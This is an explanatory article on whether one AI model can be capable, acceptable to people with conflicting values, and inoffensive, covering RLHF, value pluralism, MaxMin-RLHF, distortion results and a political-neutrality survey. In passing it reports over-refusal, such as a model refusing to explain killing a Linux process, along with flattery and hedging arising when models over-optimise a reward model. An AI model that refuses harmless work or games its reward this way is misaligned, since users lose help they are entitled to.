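# Trade-offs between capability, acceptability to diverse audiences and inoffensive output in AI models

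## The three aims and how a model's behaviour is set

Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, face a trade-off between capability, acceptability and inoffensiveness. A company trains one model and offers it to people who differ in religion, politics, nationality, age and sense of humour. It wants the model to do difficult work well, to give answers that people who disagree with each other find fair, and to avoid insulting anyone. Whether one model can achieve all three aims is an open question, and the answer depends largely on what the aims mean and how developers build behaviour into a model.

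*Capability* is how well a model does the tasks people give it, which researchers measure by test scores or by completed work such as a repaired program. *Pluralist acceptability* is how far people with conflicting values each find a model's output reasonable, even where they disagree with it. For example, a supporter and an opponent of abortion rights might both accept the same summary of the debate. *Inoffensive output* is output that its audience does not find insulting, demeaning or improper. Output can easily be inoffensive without being acceptable. A refusal to discuss abortion insults almost no one, but the supporter and the opponent may both find it unreasonable.

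### Offence, harm and conflicting values

An answer is harmful if it leaves someone worse off, and offensive if its audience takes it as an insult or a breach of decency. A politely worded answer that gives the wrong drug dose is harmful but not offensive, while a crude joke about a bishop may offend a reader without harming anyone. Some output is both, such as text that denigrates an ethnic group and encourages discrimination against it.

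Developers have found it hard to separate harm from offence. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI's researchers encountered this problem while building InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They first had raters mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful", then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text. Raters instead judged whether an answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant, whether it denigrated a protected class, and whether it contained sexual or violent content. Raters can answer these questions by reading the text, partly because the questions are closer to offence. Most published measurements nonetheless concern harm. A model's refusal to explain a nerve agent is weak evidence about how it will handle a joke, so findings about safety can't be applied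 directly to inoffensiveness.

*Value pluralism* is the philosophical view that there are several real values, which can conflict and have no single correct ranking. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite Thomas Nagel and Joseph Raz, among others, for this view. Unlike a relativist, who thinks a moral claim is true only relative to the standards of some culture or person, a pluralist can hold that cruelty is wrong everywhere and also that two decent people may rank honesty and kindness differently. A developer who accepts pluralism can therefore rule out some answers altogether while leaving many others open.

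Neither view follows from the fact that people disagree. The philosopher John Rawls described modern democracies as containing incompatible yet reasonable doctrines. In *Pluralistic Alignment*, a lecture at Stanford, Sorensen (2025) contrasts this description with the usual assumption in AI training that there is a single set of intentions and values to aim for.

### From raw text to a finished assistant

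A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text, mostly from the web. This training gives it knowledge but not a habit of answering questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a large model at this stage continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, followed by the governor of Florida and unrelated web text. A comparable model with further training named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

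That further training is called *post-training*, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People or other models write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. InstructGPT's developers used about 13,000 prompts for this step. Tülu 3, a later model with a fully public training recipe, was trained on about a million examples, most of them machine-written.

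Imitation works poorly for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can demonstrate, such as tact. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) handles these by asking for comparisons. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each request. The developers then fitted a *reward model*, which predicts how highly human raters would score an answer. For a request $x$, a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the quantity to minimise is

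$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score, $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, and $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people made become more likely under the model. The loss, which training minimises, is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two points. Only the gap matters, since adding the same amount to every score changes nothing.

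Next comes *policy optimisation*. The model ("policy" is the term for a model under this kind of training) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

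The policy is $\pi$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. The first term is the average score of the answers. The second is a penalty for drift, in which the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The objective therefore favours the highest score that can be reached without changing the model too much.

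Together, the two formulas can make an answer that a large minority prefers rare in the model's output. Suppose 60 raters in 100 prefer answer A to answer B. The loss is then smallest when A's score is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points, higher than B's. The best policy under the second formula multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If A and B started out equally likely, the model gives A 60% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and about 98% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1, although 40 raters in 100 prefer B. Only experiments can show how much variety real models lose in this way.

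Raters often disagree. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and OpenAI had chosen them partly for their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that such raters' judgements become the "human preferences" a model learns, while project managers and clients often decide which values take priority.

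The drift penalty exists because the reward model only approximates what people want. If optimisation goes too far, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Lambert lists hedging, flattery, constant apology and over-refusal as symptoms in early chat models. A *refusal* is declining a request, and *over-refusal* is declining a harmless one. In a well-known case from 2023, a user asked how to kill a Linux process, meaning how to stop a program, and the model replied that it could not advise on harming processes "or any other living being". Lambert attributes such behaviour partly to the algorithm, but also to the developers' guidelines for training data, which set the balance between caution and help, and to the set-up in which a model runs. He adds that such refusals have since become less prominent.

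Models are increasingly trained for capability in a separate stage, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests, and rewards the model accordingly. No comparable program exists for checking acceptability or inoffensiveness, so training for these still relies on people's preferences or written principles.

### Written principles and system prompts

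Developers now write down the behaviour they want. Anthropic once trained its model Claude on a list of simple principles, such as choosing the response that is least racist or sexist. In January 2026 the company published a long document that explains its reasons instead (Fortune, 2026). In an interview that Lambert quotes, Amanda Askell of Anthropic described how such a text can be used in training. The model generates requests that bear on a desired trait, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they show the trait, so the written description replaces part of the raters' work.

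Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, generally prefer judgement to strict rules. They argue that rules are predictable and make violations easy to spot, but fail in situations their writers did not foresee. They also insist that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". OpenAI, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), relies more on an explicit order of authority. A few hard rules bind everyone, but most of the rest are defaults that users, or the businesses that build on the model, can override. If a user asks the model to roast them, the request generally overrides the default against abuse.

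The last influence, the *system prompt*, needs no training. It is text that the business deploying a model places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The business can use it to tell the model to talk like a pirate, or that its readers are children. The same model can therefore behave quite differently in two products, and behaviour that people blame on the model sometimes comes from the system prompt.

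### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three things a developer might mean by a model that respects diverse values. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate them in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets.

*Overton pluralism* means giving the whole range of reasonable views in one answer. The model might reply that some residents want a broad expansion, others would accept one with exemptions, and others prefer to keep current access. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population hold it. This approach risks false balance, and someone still has to decide which views to include.

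*Steerable pluralism* means answering faithfully from a particular perspective when asked to. A model told to put access for people with limited mobility first might reply, "Expand the scheme only where step-free routes and disabled parking remain." The developer must decide which perspectives to allow, and a crude label for a perspective can lead the model to stereotype the people it names.

*Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a given population would. If half the residents favour broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should reply "Expand it broadly" in about half of its conversations, and give the other answers in proportion. This suits survey simulation better than it suits individual users, because each user sees only one sampled answer and the population's ugly opinions also appear in proportion. The choice of population also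 matters. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case in which two equally large groups favour an option at 80% and 20%, and a model swaps the two figures. The model's overall figure is still 50%, which matches the combined population, even though its figure for each group is wrong.

All three describe what a model does. Pluralist acceptability describes how people receive it, and an impeccably broad answer can still annoy every side.

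### One request from three people

Suppose three people send a model the same request for five jokes about clergy. One is a stand-up comedian preparing a late set at a club. Another teaches thirteen-year-olds and wants material for a lesson on satire. The third edits a religious charity's newsletter, which several ministers read.

The model could refuse because such jokes may hurt believers. This would be over-refusal, since nobody here has asked for anything dangerous. Refusing keeps the jokes from anyone who might mind them, but it also leaves the work undone, and the charity's editor may resent the suggestion that asking was wrong. A person who thinks religion should be off limits to comedy would approve of the refusal, but the three who asked would not.

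A bland answer does better. In it, a vicar announces that the church has all the money it needs for the roof, but the bad news is that the money is still in the congregation's pockets. The charity can print that. The teacher gets a joke but not satire, because it attacks nothing, and the comedian gets nothing usable. The answer causes almost no offence, and whether it counts as capable depends on who is asking. Acceptability is harder to judge because, although few people will object, the comedian may notice that someone has decided how harshly the church may be mocked.

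The developer could also give everyone the same moderately sharp answer, such as jokes about a preacher's private jet and a bishop's expenses. The teacher is happy, the comedian can use two of the five jokes, and some of the ministers feel insulted. Many people consider a fixed answer fair because it is predictable and treats everyone alike. But making the jokes milder or sharper would make the answer better for one of these customers and worse for another.

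An adapted answer draws on the system prompt or on what the user has explained. The comedian gets jokes with some malice in them, the teacher gets jokes about hypocrisy with a note on how each one works, and the charity gets jokes about the roof. This is steerable pluralism, and for these three users it meets every aim best. Overton pluralism would give each of them the full range from gentle to savage, and distributional pluralism might give the charity the savage jokes. Steerable pluralism has drawbacks that the other answers avoid. The model has to guess who people are or take their word for it. Jokes also spread, so a minister may see the comedian's version online. OpenAI's roasting example is easier in this respect because the person who asks is also the target, whereas the clergy have not consented. And if the model will joke about vicars but not about imams, users who compare its answers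 will see a double standard.

### Four answers

People who work on these questions disagree about how much a single model can achieve, and four positions are common. Some think no single model can satisfy everyone, because training cannot remove the conflicts between people's values. Others think one model can be acceptable across political divides if it treats opposing sides alike and keeps its own opinions out of its answers. A third group would let output rules differ by context and community, so that the club and the charity each get a model that suits them. A fourth group puts truth and free expression before avoiding offence, and argues that a model fails the people who rely on it when it trims its answers to spare feelings.

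## The view that no single model can satisfy everyone

On this view, some conflicts between people's values are permanent, so a single model will always disappoint someone. Gardels makes the case by comparing societies in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, an essay in the magazine Noema. In 2023 China's internet regulator required AI-generated content to embody "core socialist values" and to avoid anything that undermines national unity. By contrast, an early OpenAI mission statement described AI as an extension of individual human wills. A model cannot both obey the Chinese rule and satisfy a user who wants frank criticism of the Communist Party.

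Examples like this show only that people now make incompatible demands. Supporters rely on a philosophical argument about values, and on mathematical results about how developers learn from raters, to argue that better training could never reconcile those demands.

### Conflicts between real goods

The philosophical argument comes from Isaiah Berlin, a twentieth-century historian of ideas, who held that people can achieve some good ends only at the expense of others. More liberty may mean less equality, and a judge who shows mercy may fall short of justice. Berlin thought the goods themselves conflict, so even a wise and knowledgeable person with unlimited time and resources would have to give something up. He and the philosopher Bernard Williams added that no general procedure settles such conflicts, whether by converting every value into a common unit or by always ranking one above another.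 As Queloz stresses, this goes further than Rawls's point about groups with different doctrines. Someone who asks for an opinion on a poem may want both honesty and kindness, and a model trained for that person alone would still have to choose between them.

Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, applies Berlin's view to language models. He starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that true things form a connected web and lies do not fit into it. If so, a model can infer facts that its training data does not state. For example, it can infer that San Francisco is west of New York from the fact that New York is east of San Francisco. It can also reject a false statement because it contradicts many true ones.

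Queloz argues that if Berlin is right, models lose much of this help in ethics. When two beliefs about geography contradict each other, at least one is mistaken. But honesty can give someone a reason to tell a friend the truth while kindness gives them a reason to keep quiet, and neither reason is mistaken. The person has to judge which matters more in this case. The other reason still counts, which is why people sometimes apologise after making the right choice. A developer who removes such conflicts to make the training data consistent therefore makes the data less accurate.

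Developers can instead train a model to show the conflicts between values. Sorensen and colleagues built Kaleido, which lists the values that bear on a situation and scores the relevance of each. Queloz replies that Kaleido cannot use consistency to fill gaps in its data, and that its relevance scores mostly reflect how likely GPT-4, the source of its training data, was to mention a value. He adds that even a model with perfect information about what people consider relevant would leave the decision to the user, because only the person who acts can judge what matters most to them.

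Utilitarians reject Berlin's premise and measure every good by a single standard, such as the satisfaction of preferences. The psychologist Joshua Greene argues that people should make their values clear and consistent before putting them into machines. Even if Berlin is right, his argument does not fully support the first position. Pluralists deny that values share a common unit, but they allow that people can have good reasons for putting one value first in a particular case. Users could therefore find a model's judgement reasonable without agreeing on a ranking of values. Ethics also has some structure that a model can use. For example, anyone who knows that it is wrong to torment dogs can infer that it is wrong to torment cats. Queloz concludes only that moral truths will be significantly harder for models to learn.

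### What a vote leaves out

Berlin denied that a number can express how much a person values an answer. Even if it can, as the mathematical arguments assume, problems remain. Suppose 100 raters compare three answers. Sixty love A, forty love B, and everyone likes C, a compromise, almost as much as their favourite.

| Answer | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 | Average | Value to the worse-off group |
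|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

C is the best answer to give everyone, but A wins the vote. If raters always choose the answer they value more, the same 60 raters choose A over both B and C, because they value A at 1 and C at only 0.9. C beats B by 60 to 40. A comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not by how much, so a majority rater's slight preference for A over C counts as much as a minority rater's strong preference for C over A.

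A reward model fitted to these votes repeats the error. Suppose the developer collects equal numbers of each comparison and minimises the pairwise loss. At the minimum, each answer's predicted share of wins, added up over its two opponents, equals its actual share. A wins 0.6 of its comparisons with B and 0.6 of those with C. By symmetry, A leads C by the same amount as C leads B. If that lead is $a$, then

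$$\sigma(a)+\sigma(2a)=0.6+0.6=1.2, \qquad a\approx 0.27$$

Policy optimisation amplifies this modest lead. If the three answers start equally likely and the drift penalty $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model gives A about 93% of the time and C about 6%. The average value to the raters is then about 0.62, when it could have been 0.9.

The error depends on how decisive the raters are. Real raters waver between answers they like almost equally, so how often they waver indicates how strongly they feel. Suppose raters waver over gaps of 0.1 but never over the larger gaps. If the minority chooses B over C as consistently as the majority chooses A over C, then A gets the highest fitted score only if they make those choices more than seven times in eight. If they waver more than that, C comes first.

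Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a similar weakness with a single rater. One kind of action is always worth 1 to the rater. Another is worth 10, but the rater recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise scores it 0. The rater therefore prefers the first kind in most comparisons, although the second scores 4 on average.

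Now suppose everyone values C at only 0.5. Each rater still ranks the answers in the same order, so the votes and the fitted scores stay the same. But A now has the highest average, 0.6 against 0.5, while C still does more for the worse-off group, because A gives forty people nothing. A developer who wants to maximise the average should train the model to give A, and one who wants to protect the worse-off group should train it to give C. More data about preferences cannot settle which developer is right, because the two disagree about whether general benefit or fairness matters more, which is the kind of conflict Berlin described.

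Tossing a coin between A and B also gives each group 0.5 on average, but each toss leaves one group with nothing. If the sixty get A and the forty get B, everyone gets 1, but the model no longer treats all its users alike.

### Protecting the smaller group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove what they call an impossibility result about training with a single reward model. They divide the population into groups and give each group its own reward function. A developer who fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons in effect averages the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. Chakraborty and colleagues then compare the resulting policy with a policy optimised for one group alone. Scored by that group's own reward function, the difference between the two is the group's *alignment gap*, and for group $u$ it is at least

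$$K\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{\beta^2}$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share, $\epsilon$ measures how much its preferences differ from those of the other groups, $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty, and $K$ combines constants that describe the reward functions and the model. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their preferences, from 0 if they match to 1 if they are completely opposed. A stronger drift penalty shrinks the bound because it keeps both policies close to the starting point.

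The bound is larger for smaller groups. With a 60/40 split it is 1.5 times as large for the minority as for the majority, and with a 90/10 split it is nine times as large. These ratios are less certain than the overall pattern, because the proof outline squares the mismatch between the reward functions and the published formula does not. Despite the word "impossibility", the result shows only that a group does worse than it would with its own model, not whether it would find the shared model acceptable.

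Chakraborty and colleagues in fact propose a single model as the remedy. Their method first sorts the raters. It starts with a chosen number of reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats these steps until the assignments settle. Policy optimisation then proceeds in rounds. In each round the algorithm finds the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest score, and adjusts the policy to raise that score. The objective is

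$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Without the drift penalty, this would select C in the original 60/40 example. With C at 0.5, C and the coin toss would tie.

The tests used small models and simulated raters. In the first, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on film reviews. Four-fifths of the raters preferred positive text and one-fifth preferred short text. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long text, while the remedy produced text that was both positive and short.

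The second test used a model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. With two groups of equal size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. With ten majority raters for each minority rater, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 then compared the trained models with the original one. Across three pairs of groups, the model trained on this unbalanced data won 45% to 46% of comparisons by the minority's standards, while the model trained with the remedy won 56% to 60%. The remedy also slightly improved results for the majority.

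Nobody lost, which suggests that the groups' wishes were largely compatible, as text can plainly be both positive and short. The tests are therefore weak evidence about cases like A and B, where one group can gain only if the other loses. In such cases the remedy can greatly lower the average. If only one person in a hundred preferred B, always giving A would produce an average of 0.99, but protecting the worse-off group would still reduce it to 0.5.

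The remedy also requires a way to decide which group is worst off. A group's comparisons determine its scores only up to an added constant, so someone has to choose a common zero before comparing scores across groups. Berlin would have objected that no common scale exists.

### Losing the average as well

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask a more modest question: whether RLHF serves users well on average. They divide the best average value that any permitted policy could achieve by the average that a training method achieves. The method's *distortion* is this ratio in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that users may get a third of the value they could have had. In the 60/40 example, a model that always gives A has a ratio of 1.5.

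In their set-up, each user gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and prefers answer $x$ to answer $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(k(u(x)-u(y))\big)$, where $u(x)$ is the value the user gives $x$ and $k$ measures how decisive users are. When $k$ is 5, a user picks the better of two answers 99% of the time if they value them at 1 and 0, and 62% of the time if they value them at 0.6 and 0.5.

Some distortion turns out to be unavoidable. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

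$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

which is about 2.5 when $k$ is 5. The proof constructs a population whose votes reveal nothing. Suppose that about 2.5% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. Every comparison then splits evenly, because the few who care a great deal cancel out the many who hardly care. The special answer is worth about 2.5 times as much on average as any other, but even unlimited votes of this kind would not identify it.

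RLHF can do much worse than this minimum. Without a limit on drift, its worst-case distortion is at least about $k$ when $k$ is large, and grows no faster than $k^2$. With a limit, it can grow exponentially. This happens because the reward model gives each answer a single score, and when users disagree, there may be no set of scores that reproduces the votes on every pair. The fit then gives more weight to the pairs that raters compared more often. Suppose raters mostly compared each of two answers with a popular third, which the original model almost never produces. The drift limit forces the trained model to choose between the first two, and their scores may put them in the wrong order.

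An alternative, *Nash learning from human feedback*, looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a vote. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum, with or without a limit on drift. However, it does not solve the problem in the 60/40 example. If the raters are fully decisive, A beats both rivals, so Nash learning also chooses A.

The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models. It ranks models by fitting one score to each, much as a reward model scores answers, so the top model may not be the one users would find most useful on average, which is a problem for anyone who measures capability by such rankings.

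These results describe worst cases for one request at a time, so they cannot show how badly deployed models serve their users. They also concern only averages. With C at 0.5, a distortion-free method would always give A, and the forty would get nothing.

### The alignment trilemma

*The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, a November 2025 workshop paper by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, argues more broadly that no RLHF system can have all of the following properties. It calls this the *alignment trilemma*.

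- *Representativeness*: the estimate of how much people value the policy on average, which comes from the reward model, is within $\varepsilon$ of the true average.
- *Tractability*: the data and computation required grow no faster than a polynomial, such as a square or a cube, in the size of the problem and the precision wanted.
- *Robustness*: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average value stays above a chosen minimum when conditions change, for example through an attack or a shift in what users ask.

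Up to a constant factor, they claim that a policy with the first and third properties requires at least

$$\frac{\kappa\cdot 2^{d}}{\varepsilon^{2}\,n\,\delta}$$

operations, where $d$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context, $n$ is the size of the population, and $\kappa$ is a factor that they do not define. Each added dimension doubles the cost, and at 50 dimensions $2^d$ is already about $10^{15}$.

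Sahoo and colleagues suggest three ways to relax the requirements. A developer could represent only core values, such as about 30 drawn from human rights. It could defend only against likely threats, such as a hundred realistic scenarios. Or it could accept the enormous cost in fields such as medical diagnosis, where one very reliable system may be worth more than many cheap ones.

The paper claims to prove the trilemma but contains no derivation of the bound and no mathematical appendix. Its discussion of limitations refers to "complexity sketches". The formula is also puzzling. Since $n$ is in the denominator, a larger population makes the bound smaller, yet elsewhere in the paper the cost rises with the population.

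The definition of representativeness is much weaker than its name suggests. In the 60/40 example, a policy that always gives A has an average value of 0.6. If the reward model also estimates 0.6, the error is zero and the policy counts as perfectly representative, even though 40% of raters get nothing. A policy that everyone hated would also count if the estimate was accurate.

An average is also fairly easy to estimate. If people rate a fixed policy between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 18,500 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average rating to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the population. Sahoo and colleagues say that 10 to 100 million samples are needed. That number would be plausible for separate estimates in a thousand groups, but their definition does not require separate estimates.

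A model that refuses every request might have all three properties. It is cheap to train, a survey can measure what people think of it, and an attack will not change its behaviour. Whether it counts as robust depends on the minimum level of robustness required, which the paper does not specify.

Even if the trilemma between representativeness, tractability and robustness were proven, it would not settle whether one model can be capable, acceptable and inoffensive. Representativeness is the closest match to acceptability, but it concerns only the accuracy of an average. Tractability concerns the resources needed for training, not how well the finished model works. An answer can be robust in the trilemma's sense and still insult people.

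### Accepting an answer that is nobody's favourite

Casper and colleagues agree that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. They list this among the fundamental problems of RLHF and note that developers usually treat disagreement between raters as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail. But in an appendix they call the point "trivial" and describe it as a limitation of "AI alignment itself". Developers who train a single policy have to choose when groups want incompatible things, whatever procedure they use. For example, a company that trains its model on written principles instead of votes must still decide which principles to write.

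This reply means that RLHF is not especially to blame, but it also extends the first position to every other method. That makes the position less informative, because schools and courts also serve people who disagree, and few would call them impossible. Casper and colleagues similarly point to democracies, which generally fail to satisfy everyone's preferences but tend to be more acceptable than less democratic systems. They recommend studying whether a developer's way of combining people's preferences is itself acceptable.

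The comparison has limits. People who lose an election may accept the result partly because they can win the next one, whereas users have no vote on how a company trains its model. They can switch to a competitor, which gives them some protection if the competitor's model behaves differently.

But the comparison does show that proving one model cannot give everyone their favourite answer does not settle whether it can give everyone an acceptable one. Suppose people accept any answer that they value at 0.5 or more. A is then acceptable to sixty raters, and C is acceptable to all hundred in both versions of the example, although it is nobody's favourite. If people accept only answers that they value at 0.6 or more, C is acceptable to no one, because they all value it at 0.5.

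Whether a single model can satisfy everyone probably depends on the request, since an acceptable compromise is easier to find for a summary of the abortion debate than for jokes about clergy.

Raters who always vote for the answer they prefer cast the same votes whether they find a possible compromise answer excellent or barely tolerable. A developer who wants to know whether a compromise exists therefore has to ask people which answers they accept as well as which they prefer. Acceptance is also the basis of maximum equal approval, a standard of neutrality for a single model that serves opposing sides.

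## The view that one even-handed model can be acceptable across political divides

People who disagree about abortion may still agree that an answer describes both positions fairly. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) builds a standard of neutrality on this possibility. Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, California, would ask supporters of each side whether an answer fairly includes their view among others, even if they disagree with the answer or would prefer a different one. He argues that, by default, a model should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side consider fair to them, provided that the same percentage of each side thinks so.

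Stray adapted this idea from Wikipedia, where people with opposing views must share one article. Under the "neutral point of view" policy, editors should write a text in which all the major participants in a dispute would recognise their own views, stated accurately and as completely as the context permits. Stray adds a way to measure success. A developer could survey people about many versions of an answer, train a model to predict how each side would judge a new one, and use the predictions in post-training, much as RLHF uses a reward model.

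He thinks developers need such a standard because models already influence voters. In an early 2024 experiment, Yujin Potter and colleagues had people talk about politics with several language models. Nobody had told the models to persuade anyone, but people of every political orientation became up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden.

One response would be to train a model never to change anyone's vote, by repeating the experiment many times and penalising the model whenever voting intentions moved. Stray argues that the resulting model would be worse. The penalty would be the same whether a lie or a good argument had changed someone's mind, so training would favour answers that hid or misstated important facts to keep opinions as they were. Safety researchers described a similar problem in 2016, when they noted that a robot penalised for every change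 to its surroundings has a reason to stop people from changing anything either. Restricting a model to true statements doesn't remove bias, because the model can still mislead people by choosing which ones to include.

Stray would let a model persuade people, as long as both sides think it has presented their case fairly. He compares this to the work of professional mediators, who try to favour everyone equally rather than favour no one.

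### Maximum equal approval

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define this standard, *maximum equal approval*, formally. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, let $s_1(x,y)$ and $s_2(x,y)$ be the two sides' approval, either as a percentage of people or as an average rating. One answer beats another if it has higher approval on one side and at least as much on the other. The answers that no other answer beats form the *Pareto frontier*, $\mathcal{P}(x)$. The maximum equal approval answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest difference between the sides:

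$$y_x^* = \arg\min_{y\in\mathcal{P}(x)} \big|s_1(x,y)-s_2(x,y)\big|$$

Suppose a user asks whether the government should impose stricter gun control, and a survey gives these results.

| Answer | Approval by supporters of gun control | Approval by supporters of gun rights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case for gun control | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| The case for gun rights | 35% | 75% | 40 points |
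| Both cases | 55% | 52% | 3 points |
| A remark that the issue is complex | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

The remark has perfectly equal approval, but it is not on the frontier because every other answer beats it. A bland answer therefore can't win merely by disappointing everyone equally. Of the other answers, the one that gives both cases wins because it has by far the smallest difference in approval.

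The rule can still lead to a questionable choice. Suppose the survey had compared only two drafts, D and E. Among supporters of gun control, 70% approve of D and 61% approve of E. Among supporters of gun rights, 62% approve of D and 63% approve of E. Neither draft beats the other, because each side prefers a different one. The rule selects E because the gap between the sides is two points, compared with eight for D. Yet E's approval is nine points lower than D's among supporters of gun control and only one point higher among supporters of gun rights.

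Stray and colleagues mention two alternatives to using the difference between the two scores. Using their ratio also favours E, but choosing the answer whose lower score is highest favours D, with 62% to E's 61%. They expect the three methods to agree in theory, because small changes of wording should move approval gradually, so that some answer on the frontier has exactly equal approval. But an equal answer would not remove the objection. If D and E are both on the frontier, equal approval must lie between 62% and 63%. Compared with D, supporters of gun control would lose at least seven points and supporters of gun rights would gain at most one, so someone who cares mainly about total approval would still choose D.

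The rule also does not depend on how many people are on each side. If 90% of the population supported gun control, 75% of all people would approve of the case for gun control and only about 55% would approve of the answer that gives both cases, but the rule would still select the answer that gives both. Stray and colleagues regard this as a protection for minorities, and it reverses ordinary RLHF's tendency to follow the majority. They add that a developer could weight the sides by size instead.

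### A survey of 7,434 Americans

Stray and colleagues recruited 7,434 people in the United States to find out whether answers with broad approval exist. They chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, including abortion, deportation, the death penalty, school vouchers and taxes on the wealthy. Participants stated their position on an issue before rating an answer about it, and that position, not a party label, determined their side. Most took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others.

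The researchers used 200 questions, ten for each issue, nearly all taken from Reddit posts and lightly edited. Some were neutral, such as "What are your opinions on gun control?", and others were loaded, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" Five models answered each question with minimal instructions. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side, then condensed the two into a balanced answer with paragraphs of equal length, a short opening and a closing remark on the trade-offs. Each side's paragraph came first in half of the balanced answers. The instructions set a length of 150 words.

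Each participant read four answers, each on a different issue, without knowing which model had written them. They rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer, including "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair", for a total of 208,152 ratings. Stray and colleagues converted these to a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement), with 0.5 as neutral. The table shows each kind of answer's average approval across the 20 issues and the number of issues on which it was the maximum equal approval answer.

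| Kind of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
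| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |

On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers on hate speech and school vouchers reached 0.70 with both, but high approval from both sides was harder to achieve on abortion and healthcare. The balanced answer won most often, on the same proportion of issues under all three ways of measuring balance. Grok's default answers had almost equal average approval from the two sides, but the balanced answers scored higher with both, which shows why the definition needs the frontier as well as equal approval. Grok's approval also varied widely by issue, since its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation, and the average hides these differences.

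An average score of 0.60 could result if 70% of people agreed with the statement and 30% disagreed, or if 40% agreed and everyone else had no opinion. The averages therefore show mild approval on both sides, but not what share of people on each side found an answer acceptable. They also pool ten questions on each issue, so a kind of answer could do well on an issue overall and still fail on one question.

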